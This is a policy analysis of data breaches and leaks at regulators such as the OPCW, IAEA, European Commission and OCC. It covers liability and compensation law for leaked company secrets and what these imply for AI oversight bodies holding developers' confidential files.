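The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how the information spread. The inspector engaged university professors against instructions and gave them a USB drive that supposedly contained only public material. Forensic analysis found documents and images on it that were classified as Highly Protected, the classification the OPCW also uses for companies' process diagrams. The inspector exchanged drafts with the professors through a personal Gmail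 account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. A second inspector kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation.

Both had signed secrecy agreements and refused to cooperate with the inquiry, which could not establish who sent the assessment to the website. WikiLeaks published six more documents that winter, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*. The OPCW introduced compulsory confidentiality training, with a statement that staff must sign every year, and began comparing its rules with those of six other organisations.

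The inquiry is good evidence of how the files moved, because it rests on a forensic examination and interviews with 29 people. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the OPCW was investigating its own critics. A United Nations document (2020) summarises the account of a former inspector, who rejected the label "whistleblower" and said the team had serious misgivings in mid-2018 about whether a chemical attack had happened.

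Good pay and the threat of prison may do little to deter someone from leaking if they believe their employer is hiding the truth. AI regulators should expect such disputes with their staff, because evaluators already disagree about how dangerous particular models are. Giving staff the right to record a dissent in the official file, where every authorised reader would see it, might reduce the temptation to leak the file.

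The IAEA's loss in 2012 was smaller. A group with an Iranian-sounding name, Parastoo, posted the contact details of scientists who had worked with the agency and demanded an inquiry into Israel's nuclear programme. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) puts the number of scientists at more than 100. The agency's spokeswoman said in Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012) that the data came from an old server the agency had already shut down. According to Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012), nobody had wiped the server.

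The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, was confident that the hackers had taken no information from nuclear inspections, but admitted that the agency did not know everything about the incident (The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didnt steal sensitive nuclear information*). The group then posted more data to prove that it could reach sensitive information, and the agency declined to comment, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. Amano may well have been right, but outsiders could not check his assurance, and a company with secrets on the agency's systems could not have checked it either.

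### Breaches at bodies that oversee AI

Attackers have also broken into bodies that supervise AI, though no public report describes the theft of a developer's confidential file from one of them. In the most serious case, on 19 March 2026, a group used a compromised version of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, to steal a key to the European Commission's cloud accounts. The Commission's security team noticed five days later, after the thieves had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, according to BeyondMachines (2026).

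The stolen data belonged to as many as 71 users of the Commission's web-hosting service, 42 of them within the Commission. On 28 March another group published 350 gigabytes of it, including emails, databases and confidential documents (Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says*). A spokesman said the attack had not affected the Commission's internal systems (Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026)). The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers five months later, so the stolen data cannot have included any replies to them.

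Two months earlier, the Commission had found traces of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile phones. It contained the incident within nine hours, but the attackers may have seen some names and phone numbers, according to a Commission statement reproduced by CDE Almería. The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands, had a breach at about the same time. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Incident bij de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens en de Raad voor de rechtspraak* (2026) attributes it to a flaw in Ivanti's phone-management software.

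Phone numbers are a minor loss compared with model weights, but they can help a spy work out whom to approach or impersonate. A message that seems to come from an AI Office evaluator might persuade a developer's engineer to open an account or send a file.

### Which safeguards would have mattered

The EDGAR trades would not have happened if the SEC had held less real company data. Companies could have put invented figures in their test filings, which would have made the filings worthless to traders. The SEC later stopped collecting social security numbers and dates of birth on several forms that did not need them, according to *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (Hoecker, 2018). An AI regulator could likewise have developers test its upload portal with a dummy file.

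Collecting too little information can also cause problems. CISA had screened plant employees for terrorist links without collecting their addresses, so after the breach it had to ask their employers to warn them. An authority should at least keep current contact details for everyone whose secrets it holds.

Deletion would have helped most at the IAEA, where the data on the old server was no longer needed. CISA's tool still held personal details that plants had submitted since December 2015, although Congress had let the programme lapse in July 2023, six months before the break-in. Officials may have kept the details in the hope that Congress would revive the programme. A law that creates a reporting duty should therefore also specify what happens to the files when the duty ends.

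Deleting old emails protects less against an intruder who stays. If officials erase every email after 90 days, someone who breaks in for a single day finds three months of messages instead of several years' worth. But someone who stays for 21 months, as the OCC's intruder did, can read almost every message before it is erased. Deletion also requires software that actually erases the data. Finland's state IT provider discovered that Ivanti's phone-management system had marked old records as deleted without erasing them, according to OffSeq's *Dutch Authorities Confirm Ivanti Zero-Day Exploit Exposed Employee Contact Data*.

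Separate systems seem to have limited several of the breaches. CISA kept its applications apart, the Commission hosted its public websites away from its internal network, and the attack on EMA reached a single application, as Oakes (2021) reported in *Updated*. The OCC also had separate systems, including a portal for banks to send it files, but its staff's emails and attachments still contained information from banks. A regulator that keeps AI developers' files in a secure system could likewise expose their contents if an official attaches a summary to an email.

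Logs are useful only if someone reads them. The OCC's investigators could analyse email logs going back to 2022, so evidence of the intrusion had probably been there from the start, but the agency looked only after Microsoft warned it. The OCC then used the logs to establish which messages the intruder had opened. Without such records, an authority may find no evidence of theft even if theft occurred. This is another reason for the European Commission to keep its own log whenever it makes a developer switch one off.

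None of these measures would reliably stop an insider who is authorized to read the file. The OPCW's access records help investigators after a leak but do not prevent copying. Computers that block USB drives would have made the Douma disclosures harder. For the most sensitive material, an authority could require two people to approve any copy.

Authorities also fail to enforce the rules they already have. The SEC's inspector general examined 21 contracts with outside experts and found that more than half of the 113 people who worked on them had signed no secrecy agreement or had signed one only after they started. On one contract, 11 people signed an average of 305 days late. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had misused the information. But the EU's rules for model evaluations rely heavily on experts' promises of confidentiality. Authorities can easily make sure experts sign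 by withholding passwords until they do.

### How much risk a second copy adds

A developer cannot estimate from these cases how likely an authority is to lose its files. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so some thefts will never be discovered. The SEC could trace the people who stole its files because they traded on a public market, where their profits followed a pattern. A rival laboratory that used a stolen method to train a better model would produce no such pattern. American cases are prominent partly because federal law requires agencies to report major incidents to Congress, and countries without such a law may have had as many.

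No one publishes a count of the authorities that hold company secrets, either. Seven of the eight cases in the table were actual breaches, and they span about 14 years. If 50 authorities held comparable files throughout that time, the breach rate would be 1 per cent per authority per year, and if 500 did, it would be 0.1 per cent. Both figures would be too low if many thefts went undetected.

Companies lose secrets too, so the total risk to a file is the wrong measure of what a disclosure duty costs. What counts is the risk that the authority's copy adds. Let c be the chance that the developer loses a file in a given year, and a the chance that the authority does. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it is:

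**c + a − ca**

The second copy therefore adds a(1 − c) to the risk of a leak. If the developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing the file and the authority has a 2 per cent chance, both invented figures, the second copy adds 1.9 percentage points. If the authority's chance were 10 per cent, it would add 9.5 points, and the total risk would almost triple, from 5 to 14.5 per cent. If the developer's own chance were 30 per cent, the same authority would add only 7 points, because in many years the file would have leaked from the developer anyway.

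The two risks are not fully independent. A developer and a regulator may both use Trivy or an Ivanti device, and one flaw could expose both. The regulator's copy then adds less risk, because the same attack would have succeeded without it. But an authority that holds many developers' files attracts more effort from attackers than any single company would. The OCC supervises every national bank in the United States, and the intruder who got into its mailboxes could see information about many of them.

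After more than a year of dealing with the EDGAR breach, Clayton accepted in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* (2019) that no system can be entirely safe. Giving a well-run authority most compute data and safety reports is probably worth the risk, because nobody can enforce a rule without them. But the authority usually doesn't need its own copy of a model's weights, because the model can be tested on the developer's machines.

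### What AI-assisted attacks change

AI models can now carry out break-ins themselves, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did during tests in 2026. Published accounts of breaches at the authorities describe more ordinary methods. For instance, the thieves who broke into the Commission's cloud accounts searched for more passwords with TruffleHog, a widely available scanning program.

The weaknesses behind these breaches are nevertheless the kind that an AI agent can search for cheaply and around the clock: a flaw in a remote-access device, an account with too many privileges, a key that a compromised tool can read. Organisations that repair such flaws more slowly will suffer more. If AI tripled an authority's yearly risk of a breach from 2 to 6 per cent, while a developer with a large security team kept its own risk at 5 per cent, the authority's copy of the data would add 5.7 percentage points to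 the combined risk instead of 1.9.

AI also makes stolen files easier to use. A person reading one email a minute would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to read the OCC's 150,000 emails. A language model could sort them in a day and pull out every remark about a particular bank. Large, untidy archives are losing the partial protection that their size gave them. Forgery has also become easier. EMA's attackers altered some emails, and an attacker today could alter thousands in a convincing style.

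AI would have made little difference to the Douma leak, which needed only a USB drive and a personal email account. It could help defenders in cases like the OCC's. A model that reviewed the access logs every night might have noticed a service account opening executives' mailboxes long before Microsoft did. But the model would need access to the logs, and perhaps to the mailboxes. The attackers who breached the Commission got in through a security tool, so an authority should give any new security tool only the access it needs.

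## Who answers for a leak and who pays

A company whose secret leaks from an authority usually bears most of the loss. The official responsible may lose a job or go to prison, but that doesn't restore the company's lead over its rivals. If the official worked for an international body, that body is usually immune from lawsuits. American and EU law provide compensation in some cases, but they work better when a government openly publishes a secret than when a thief steals it from the government.

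### How the OPCW handles a breach

Under paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for any breach of confidentiality by its staff. The treaty relies on investigation and discipline instead, and the policy of the OPCW sets out the procedure:

1. The Director-General opens an investigation when specific facts support a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules, or whenever a member state alleges a breach.
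2. A preliminary review establishes whether there is a case to answer. If there is, the Director-General may suspend a serving suspect, stop their pay or cut off their access to files.
3. Investigators collect documents and interview staff. They may consult company representatives whom a member state has nominated.
4. The Director-General reports on what happened, how serious it was and what damage it did. The full report goes to those directly involved and to any state that complained, while other states can request a version without the secrets.
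5. Serving staff who broke the rules face normal disciplinary measures. Former staff may receive a written censure, a ban on working for the OPCW again, or a cut in financial entitlements such as their provident fund.
6. In a serious case, the Director-General may waive the offender's immunity, provided that the investigation has established individual responsibility and resulting damage. A member state then has to prosecute under its own law.

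The last step depends on identifying the leaker. In its Douma inquiry, the OPCW blamed two former inspectors for serious breaches but could not establish who sent the leaked assessment to the website.

One of the two, Brendan Whelan, challenged the resulting censure before the International Labour Organisation's tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had initially sought, according to the Al-Bab article *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). This is the only known compensation from the affair, and it went to someone the OPCW had accused of a breach. Whelan (2026), in an account hostile to the organisation, adds that the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction, which included a lifetime ban on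 returning. The case concerned the disciplinary procedure and did not decide what happened in Douma.

### A commission that has only rehearsed

A state that is dissatisfied with an investigation can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Under the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), only the Director-General or a member state can start a case about a breach that involves both a state and the organisation. The company whose secret leaked cannot start such a case, but the Commission may let it make a submission if it has a substantial interest in the matter.

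A company therefore has to persuade its government to bring the case, and the government may refuse for diplomatic reasons. The company has to ask its own government even if it suspects that government of the leak.

Once a case begins, the other side has 30 days to respond, and the Commission must offer mediation within the following 21 days. If mediation fails, the Commission can hold a hearing and report on who was responsible, how much damage the breach caused and what remedy it recommends. The report is not binding. The parties can agree to binding arbitration instead, but the OPCW has little reason to agree because the treaty frees it from liability. The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) updated cross-references and left these rules unchanged.

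As of May 2016, the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission had never been asked to resolve a dispute (OPCW, 2016), and it has probably not decided one since. *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) describes a practice session on a mock case and says that the members were well equipped to act "if called upon". The OPCW's list of the Commission's documents, *Confidentiality Commission*, includes no report on a dispute, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits most of the annual reports.

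The lack of cases could mean that few company secrets have leaked from the OPCW, but it could equally mean that nobody noticed the leaks or that governments saw little point in asking for a non-binding report.

### When disclosure counts as a taking

The OPCW's policy lets each state decide whether its own law should compensate a company. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court explained in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that this rule is meant to keep a few people from bearing a burden that the whole public should carry. A company that loses a secret because of a safety inspection could argue that it is bearing such a burden.

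*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) applied the rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health and safety data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The Court held that a trade secret is property because its value lies in the right to exclude others, and that disclosing the secret destroys that right.

Compensation depended on whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy when it submitted each set of data. A statute in force from October 1972 to September 1978 created that expectation by barring the agency from disclosing trade secrets that the submitter had marked. No law guaranteed secrecy before October 1972. After September 1978, the law explicitly allowed disclosure, and a company that still submitted data accepted those terms in return for permission to sell a pesticide.

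This reasoning favours AI developers where the law contains a firm promise. It would help them less in New York, where the RAISE Act states in advance that officials may share incident reports with other government bodies.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) limits a government's ability to avoid payment by announcing its terms in advance. Massachusetts required cigarette makers to submit each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck down the law. The lead opinion stressed that the companies had always guarded their recipes, that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and that the state had offered nothing special in return, since permission to keep selling a lawful product did not count.

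The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. It distinguished the ordinary sale of produce from a licence to sell a dangerous pesticide, which it treated as a special benefit. Releasing an AI model is currently more like selling raisins, because US law does not require a licence for it. If Congress required licences for the most capable models, courts might treat a licence as a benefit given in exchange for the developer's secrets. A law that demanded more disclosure could then also weaken the developer's claim to compensation.

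Takings law fits leaks poorly because courts generally require the government to have authorised the action that caused the loss, and an official who secretly sells a training method is acting on their own. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows lawsuits over some wrongs by federal employees. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), an appeals court let a company sue over manufacturing secrets that it said the drug regulator had posted online. Because the law forbade the posting, the regulator could not defend it as a policy choice. But the Act does not cover wrongs by independent contractors or decisions that involve policy judgement. After a hack, an agency could argue that how much it spent on cybersecurity was such a decision, and the developer might get no compensation.

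### A law that pays for inspectors' mistakes

Congress closed part of this gap for chemical inspections. Section 103 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act treats an OPCW inspector's actions in the United States as the US government's own for takings claims. The government may not plead sovereign immunity, so a company can seek compensation from the US Treasury even though the treaty protects the OPCW from liability.

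The Act also eases the company's burden of proof. The company first has to make a plausible case that an inspector or OPCW official revealed its information without authority, and the government then has to disprove the claim. The court must consider, among other things, how valuable and how widely available the information was, and whether similar technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

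The company must give the US National Authority a year's notice before it files the claim. During that year, the government seeks redress through diplomacy and the treaty's procedures. If the government has to pay, its policy is to recover the money. It can sue a foreign state that directed one of its nationals, working as an inspector, to leak information, and the Act provides for sanctions against the inspector and any foreign company that knowingly helped. No one seems to have won an award under the provision, so nobody knows how much evidence a court would require. Still, it would be a good model for an AI treaty, because it puts the risk on a government that can pay and has some influence over the international body.

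### Damages against the European Union

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage caused by its institutions or staff in the course of their duties. A company must show that the institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the company, and that the breach directly caused the company's loss.

*Adams v Commission* (1985) shows that careless disclosure can meet this test. Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had secretly given the Commission evidence that the company was restricting competition in vitamins. The Commission handed copies of some documents to Roche, which used them to identify Adams. The Commission then learned that Roche might press charges but did not warn Adams, and the Swiss police arrested him at the end of 1974. The Court of Justice held the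 Commission liable for the resulting damage.

The Court nevertheless halved the compensation, partly because Adams had not warned the Commission that the documents could reveal their source. A developer that sends the AI Office a report without marking it confidential could face the same objection. Claims normally expire after five years, but the Court refused to apply this limit to someone who had learned of the breach too late to meet it.

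Companies may still recover little. In *Idromacchine v Commission* (2011), the General Court found that the Commission had breached professional secrecy by publishing damaging statements about an Italian manufacturer. It awarded €20,000 for harm to the company's reputation but rejected its claim for lost business, because the company had not proved that the publication caused the loss. If hackers stole a model from the AI Office, the developer would also have to prove that the Office's security was seriously inadequate, and Article 78 of the AI Act sets no technical standard for judging that.

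When authorities share a file with each other, it is also harder to know whom to sue over a leak. The Court addressed this problem in *Kočner v Europol* (2024), after the Slovak press published private messages from a suspect's phone that both Europol and the Slovak authorities had handled. The Court held them jointly liable, so the suspect did not have to prove which of them had leaked the messages, and awarded him €2,000. The ruling rests on Europol's regulation, and the AI Act contains no equivalent rule. Adding one would help a developer whose file had passed from the AI Office to several national regulators.

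### One leaked training method

Suppose an international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW visits a developer called Rowan. The inspectors re-run part of a training job and, in doing so, learn a method that earns Rowan an extra $10 million in profit each month. Four months later, a foreign rival starts using the same method.

Rowan first has to prove where the rival got the method. Assume that over the period there was a 30 per cent chance that the rival would discover it independently, a 5 per cent chance that it would leak from Rowan and a 2 per cent chance that it would leak from the inspectorate. Ignoring overlaps, the chance that the inspectorate was the source is 2 in 37, or about 5 per cent. A civil court normally requires more than 50 per cent. Rowan therefore needs evidence more than 17.5 times as likely to exist if the inspectorate leaked the method as if it did not. The rival's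 recent hiring of one of the inspectors might be enough, but the timing alone would not.

An authority can make it easier to prove who leaked a document by giving each reader a slightly different copy. This doesn't help when an inspector passes on an idea from memory. The burden-shifting rule in the American chemical weapons law would help Rowan more, because the government would have to explain how the rival got the method.

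The amount is just as uncertain. Rowan still has its method, so its loss is the profit it would have made while nobody else had it. That loss is $140 million if the rival would otherwise have needed another 14 months to find the method, but only $20 million if it would have needed two. Each side would hire experts to estimate when the rival would have found the method on its own. These figures exclude the harm to other countries if the method helps a hostile state build weapons, because a company cannot claim for that.

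Rowan would also have to wait four years after the leak to be paid, if notice took one year and the court case took three. If algorithms kept improving at the pace estimated for 2012 to 2023, developers would then need only one sixty-fourth of the computing power they had needed at the time of the leak to get the same result, so a court order to stop using the leaked method would be almost worthless. Money could still compensate Rowan if it was still in business. American courts add interest to compensation for a taking, but the Federal Tort Claims Act allows no interest for the period before judgment.

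Immunity may end the case early. The inspectorate cannot be sued, and the inspector has immunity for official acts unless the Director-General waives it. Even with a waiver, an inspector earning $150,000 a year would need more than 130 years' salary to pay $20 million. Rowan could claim from its own government if its country had an implementing law like the American one. Without such a law, it would probably recover nothing.

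### Penalties, bans, insurance and funds

An AI treaty could add other measures to make up for weak liability. Most would either deter leaks or compensate the company, but not both.

| Measure | Does it deter leaks? | Does it pay the company? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | Yes, among staff who fear prosecution | No | Prosecutors must identify the leaker and overcome any immunity |
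| Employment ban after service | Yes, for staff who hope to join a rival | No | It makes recruitment harder and does not stop spies |
| Insurance bought by the developer | Hardly | Yes, up to a limit | The developer pays for the authority's carelessness |
| Compensation fund | Only if the authority's contribution rises after a leak | Yes | One large claim could empty it |
| State-backed indemnity | Somewhat, because governments have money at stake | Yes | The state may contest every claim |

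An employment ban is easier to enforce than a secrecy agreement, because a new job is harder to hide than a conversation. To make the ban fair, the inspectorate could pay departing staff for a year in which they may not work for a developer. If 30 inspectors left each year on salaries of $150,000, this would cost $4.5 million, much less than Rowan's lowest estimate of its loss. The inspectorate could also hold back part of their retirement savings until the year was over, since former OPCW employees can already forfeit such savings.

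Insurers would struggle to set a price. The known breaches suggest a yearly risk of between 0.1 and 1 per cent for each authority, so the expected annual loss on $100 million of cover would be between $100,000 and $1 million. Insurers would then add a margin for thefts that nobody has discovered. Cyber insurance policies also often exclude some attacks by states, which are among the most likely thieves.

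A compensation fund can pay without deciding who was at fault. The international funds for oil spills work this way, with money from companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. A fund for leaked secrets would still have to decide whether a leak had occurred, which is harder to see than an oil spill. It could pay a fixed sum for each type of information once the evidence met a modest standard, such as the one in the American chemical weapons law. Member states should provide most of the money, because if developers paid for it all, they would be insuring one another against the inspectorate's mistakes.

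### Why organisations refuse liability

International organisations have practical reasons to refuse liability. The OPCW's annual budget is roughly €80 million, nearly all from member states, so one claim as large as Rowan's could use up a year's funding for inspections. A company under suspicion could also threaten to sue to make inspectors more cautious. And a trial would require the organisation to give a national court access to its files, which contain other companies' secrets.

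These are good arguments for immunity from national courts and against unlimited damages, but they do not justify paying nothing. The United Nations is immune from national courts, yet it accepts claims for injuries caused by its peacekeepers and generally caps compensation at $50,000 per person. Under the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, an international organisation that accepts the convention's terms is liable for damage from its satellites. If it does not pay an agreed claim within six months, the injured state can claim payment from the organisation's members.

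The closest precedent is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which created the International Seabed Authority to regulate deep-sea mining. Mining companies give the Authority valuable data on mineral deposits. The convention makes the Authority liable for the actual damage if its staff disclose industrial secrets, and a company sponsored by a member state can bring its own claim before a chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal. The sponsoring state must be notified and may submit statements. Nobody seems to have tested this rule, but states were willing to accept it for an organisation much smaller than the OPCW. An AI developer would have a stronger claim to compensation than a mining company, because mining companies choose to apply for their contracts, while the developer would have no choice about an inspection.

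If an international body is liable for a leak, its member states supply the money. They also approve its budget and elect its leadership, so they can demand better security even if liability alone may not make the body more careful. An AI treaty could let companies take claims to a confidential panel and cap payments at, say, $20 million per breach. The maximum payment would cost each state $400,000 if 50 members shared it equally. Rowan could still be left with most of a $140 million loss, and its own government could cover the rest through an indemnity like the American one.

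## Whether confidentiality guarantees make companies comply

A company that expects little compensation after a leak has good reason to be careful about what it hands over. Supporters of strong confidentiality rules argue that better protection would reduce this caution and let authorities learn more. If they are right, companies with stronger guarantees should volunteer more information, answer compulsory questions more fully and go to court less often. American judges once accepted part of this argument in the *National Parks* test, which let agencies withhold records from the public so that companies would keep providing such information.

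### A simple model of the decision

Suppose a company compares the cost of disclosing everything with the cost of holding something back. Let p be the extra chance of a leak or misuse that disclosure creates, and L the loss that would follow. Let q be the chance that the authority catches a company holding back, and F the penalty, including any lost sales if the authority restricts its products. Finally, let B be the benefits of cooperating, such as faster approval. The company discloses fully when:

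**pL < qF + B**

In an invented example, the authority catches one in five companies that withhold information, the penalty is $50 million and cooperation is worth $2 million, so the right-hand side is $12 million. In the table, disclosure is assumed to add a 2 per cent chance of a leak.

| Information | Loss if it leaks | Expected loss | Decision | Leak risk at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
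| Safety report | $20 million | $0.4 million | Disclose | 60 per cent |
| Training method | $3 billion | $60 million | Hold back | 0.4 per cent |
| Model weights | $10 billion | $200 million | Hold back | 0.12 per cent |

When a secret is worth billions, even an unlikely leak can outweigh every other consideration. If a new law halved the risk to 1 per cent, the company would still disclose the safety report and withhold the method and the weights. To obtain the method, the authority would have to cut the risk at least fivefold. Letting officials read the method only on the company's premises might achieve that, but a longer prison sentence for leakers probably would not.

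A larger penalty can also change the company's decision. A penalty of $600 million, similar to the EU's maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, would raise the right-hand side to $122 million, even with the original one-in-five chance of detection. The company would then disclose the method but not the weights. If the authority instead kept the original penalty but caught every company that withheld information, the right-hand side would be only $52 million, too little to make the company disclose the method.

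A company has to guess p, because nobody knows how often authorities lose secrets. If its estimate for the training method ranges from 0.1 to 1 per cent, it cannot tell which side of the threshold it is on. A recent breach in the news may then influence the company more than the wording of a statute.

### What experiments on surveys found

The most rigorous tests come from surveys, where researchers can make different promises to randomly chosen people and compare their responses. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, von Thurn and Miller, 1995) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that stronger assurances had no general effect on people's willingness to respond. When the questions were sensitive, assurances had a small but statistically significant effect. In an earlier experiment by Singer, people promised absolute confidentiality skipped fewer of the questions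 that others tended to avoid.

*Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, a later paper by Couper, Singer and colleagues, examined why the effect is so small. About 4,600 volunteers read invitations to imaginary surveys and rated their willingness to take part from 0 to 10. Every invitation promised confidentiality. Some also gave the chance that someone would connect the person's name with their answers (zero, one in a million or one in ten) and described the harm that could follow, such as the end of a relationship.

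A one-in-ten risk lowered willingness to take part by about 0.7 points when the topic was sensitive. A one-in-a-million risk and a promise of no risk both made almost no difference. The topic mattered much more. Willingness was about 3 points lower for surveys on sex or personal finances than for those on work or leisure. In the team's earlier experiments, which did not mention any harm, realistic levels of risk hardly affected people's decisions. A mail survey that measured actual participation also found a significant effect only when the request spelled out the harm.

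A legal duty to answer seems to increase compliance more than a promise of confidentiality. Dillman, Singer and Clark tested two confidentiality statements on census forms sent to 30,000 American households, and the choice of statement had no significant effect on the return rate. Telling people that the law required an answer significantly raised the return rate, even when the message appeared only on the envelope.

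These experiments are strong evidence about households but weaker evidence about companies. A household rarely works out how much a leak would harm it, while an AI developer pays lawyers and security staff to do so. A developer is therefore more like the volunteers who read about a specific harm, and guarantees may matter more to it than to the average person filling in a census form.

### Confidential reporting by pilots and infrastructure companies

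In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences, set up the programme in 1975. A year later NASA took over collecting the reports, because people were reluctant to confess to their own regulator. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA also waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days.

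The scheme started with a few hundred reports a month and now receives thousands. Part of the growth must come from heavier air traffic and online forms, and there is no comparable group of pilots without the scheme to measure against. The waiver also gives pilots a reason to report besides confidentiality. The scheme is still a useful precedent because it separates the body that learns about a mistake from the one that can punish it.

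The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 made companies a similar offer. If they volunteer information about weaknesses in infrastructure such as a power grid or railway, the public cannot obtain it under federal, state or local records laws. The Act also limits the use of the information in civil lawsuits, and an official who knowingly leaks it faces up to a year in prison. Hardly any companies accepted the offer at first. *Not Much Infrastructure Information Is Being Shared*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes an enquiry to the Department of Homeland Security, which had received 29 reports by the time it answered. The head of an IT industry association blamed daunting paperwork and a lack of confidence in the programme.

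Companies had made about 290 submissions to the Department of Homeland Security by January 2006, according to *Information Sharing* (2006), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The department had not specified what information it needed or how it would use it, and had issued no warnings based on what companies had sent. By August, the programme's manager reported a tenfold increase to thousands of submissions, according to ASIS International's *Sharing Critical Info with DHS Gets Easier* (2006). Congress had offered companies the same basic protections since 2002, so those protections alone cannot explain the increase. The number of submissions also doesn't show how candid they were.

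The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. Its protections include limits on lawsuits, public-records requests and regulators' use of the shared information, according to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025). The government's automated sharing system had 74 non-federal users in 2016, 252 in 2020 and 87 in 2024, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The Act was in force throughout, so weaker legal protection cannot have caused the fall after 2020.

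The inspector general criticised the government's poor efforts to recruit companies. Industry officials told a House panel that sharing was too slow, that the data lacked context, and that the benefits to companies have to match or outweigh the costs (Defense Daily's *Industry Reps Say DHS Can Improve Quality, Timeliness Of Cyber Threat Information*). In the model above, B was too small. The volume of shared items recovered from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, but the increase came mainly from a single company.

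The number of items shared through the federal threat-sharing system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because a federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. A federal agency has little need of legal protection from regulators or public-records requests, so stronger guarantees of that kind probably would not have kept it in the system.

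The Act then lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November (Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange such data, had not seen "too much change" a year later, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). This suggests that legal guarantees were not essential, since sharing should otherwise have collapsed.

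Business groups describe the stakes more dramatically. In November, 35 of them asked Congress for a ten-year renewal before the Act expires again on 11 December (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Daniel's account is only one person's impression, and his members had already decided to share. But he also wants the law renewed, which makes his admission that little has changed more credible.

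### How banks reacted when their regulator lost their data

The hack of the OCC, the US bank regulator, made companies see a greater risk of leaks, even though secrecy law had not changed. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending information to the OCC electronically when the extent of the hack became public in April 2025, according to people quoted in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Sagalow (2025) cites media reports that Bank of America did the same. Banks regularly send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses, which could help hackers choose their next target.

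The banks' trade groups later confirmed the pause in a joint letter to the Treasury, published by the securities industry's association (SIFMA, 2025). Financial institutions had disconnected from the OCC and stopped sending it sensitive data after they were told of the breach. Some OCC examiners kept asking for files through the usual channels while headquarters was still investigating.

This is better evidence about AI developers than a census experiment, because large companies with valuable secrets acted at some risk to their relationship with a powerful regulator. A former OCC enforcement lawyer called the pause a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine banks. But OCC examiners could still see information on the banks' premises, so the pause changed how they got access to the banks' secrets more than it reduced what they could see.

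Citigroup did not limit its sharing. It was under a consent order, a binding agreement that subjected it to tighter supervision than its competitors. Under the model, it had more to lose from annoying the regulator, so the same leak risk did not change its behaviour. Citigroup may also have had other reasons, and one bank is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

The banks also used the breach to seek wider changes. They wanted to keep sensitive data on their own systems, where officials could read it without downloading or printing it. They wanted fewer examinations, and complained of about 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it. Fewer requests would reduce the damage from a leak, but the banks would have welcomed fewer requests even if the OCC's computers had been secure.

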